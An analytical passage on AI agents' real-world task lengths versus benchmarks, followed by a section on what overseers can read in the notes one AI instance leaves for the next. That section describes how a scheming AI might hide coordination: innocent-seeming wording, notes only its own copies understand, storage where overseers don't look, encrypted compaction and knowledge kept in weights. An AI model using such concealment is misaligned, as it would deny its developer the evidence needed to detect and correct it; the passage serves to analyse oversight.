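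In offices, where people bring background knowledge to their work, agents manage much shorter tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real task at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Faisal puts this length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Agents can complete considerably longer tasks if a lower success rate is acceptable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

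Missing context probably explains part of the gap between how AI agents perform on benchmarks and how they perform in real work, but nobody has measured how much. Real tasks are also vaguer, and some may be impossible. These causes can be hard to separate. In one of its new tasks, METR asked models to design tests that it could use in its own research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the tests useful. The models may have lacked judgement, or they may not have known what METR's staff look for in a test, which is partly a local convention.

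### What overseers can read

An AI secretly working against its developer would have a further difficulty with handoffs, because people can read what one instance leaves for the next. Copies of the same model might arrive at the same general plan without communicating, since they have the same weights, but they couldn't work out which official was friendly in March or which excuse the security team accepted. An instance would have to write those details down, where the developer could find, change or delete them.

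The amount of text is manageable because other AI systems can help read it. Innocent wording is a worse problem, since a note like "She took the report late, so agree to any small request" could appear in the files of an honest campaign or a manipulative one. An instance might also word a note so that only a copy of itself would understand the point, or save it where its overseers don't look.

Some channels are already harder to inspect. Customers whose agents use OpenAI's compaction can't read the encrypted item it produces, and knowledge in a model's weights is hard for anyone to read, including the developer. Continual learning, which stores knowledge in the weights, would therefore solve much of the handoff problem for an AI that meant harm, and would remove files in which its overseers might have found evidence of its intent. A developer could keep that evidence by requiring each session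 to pass on everything in plain language, but its agents would then learn less from experience.
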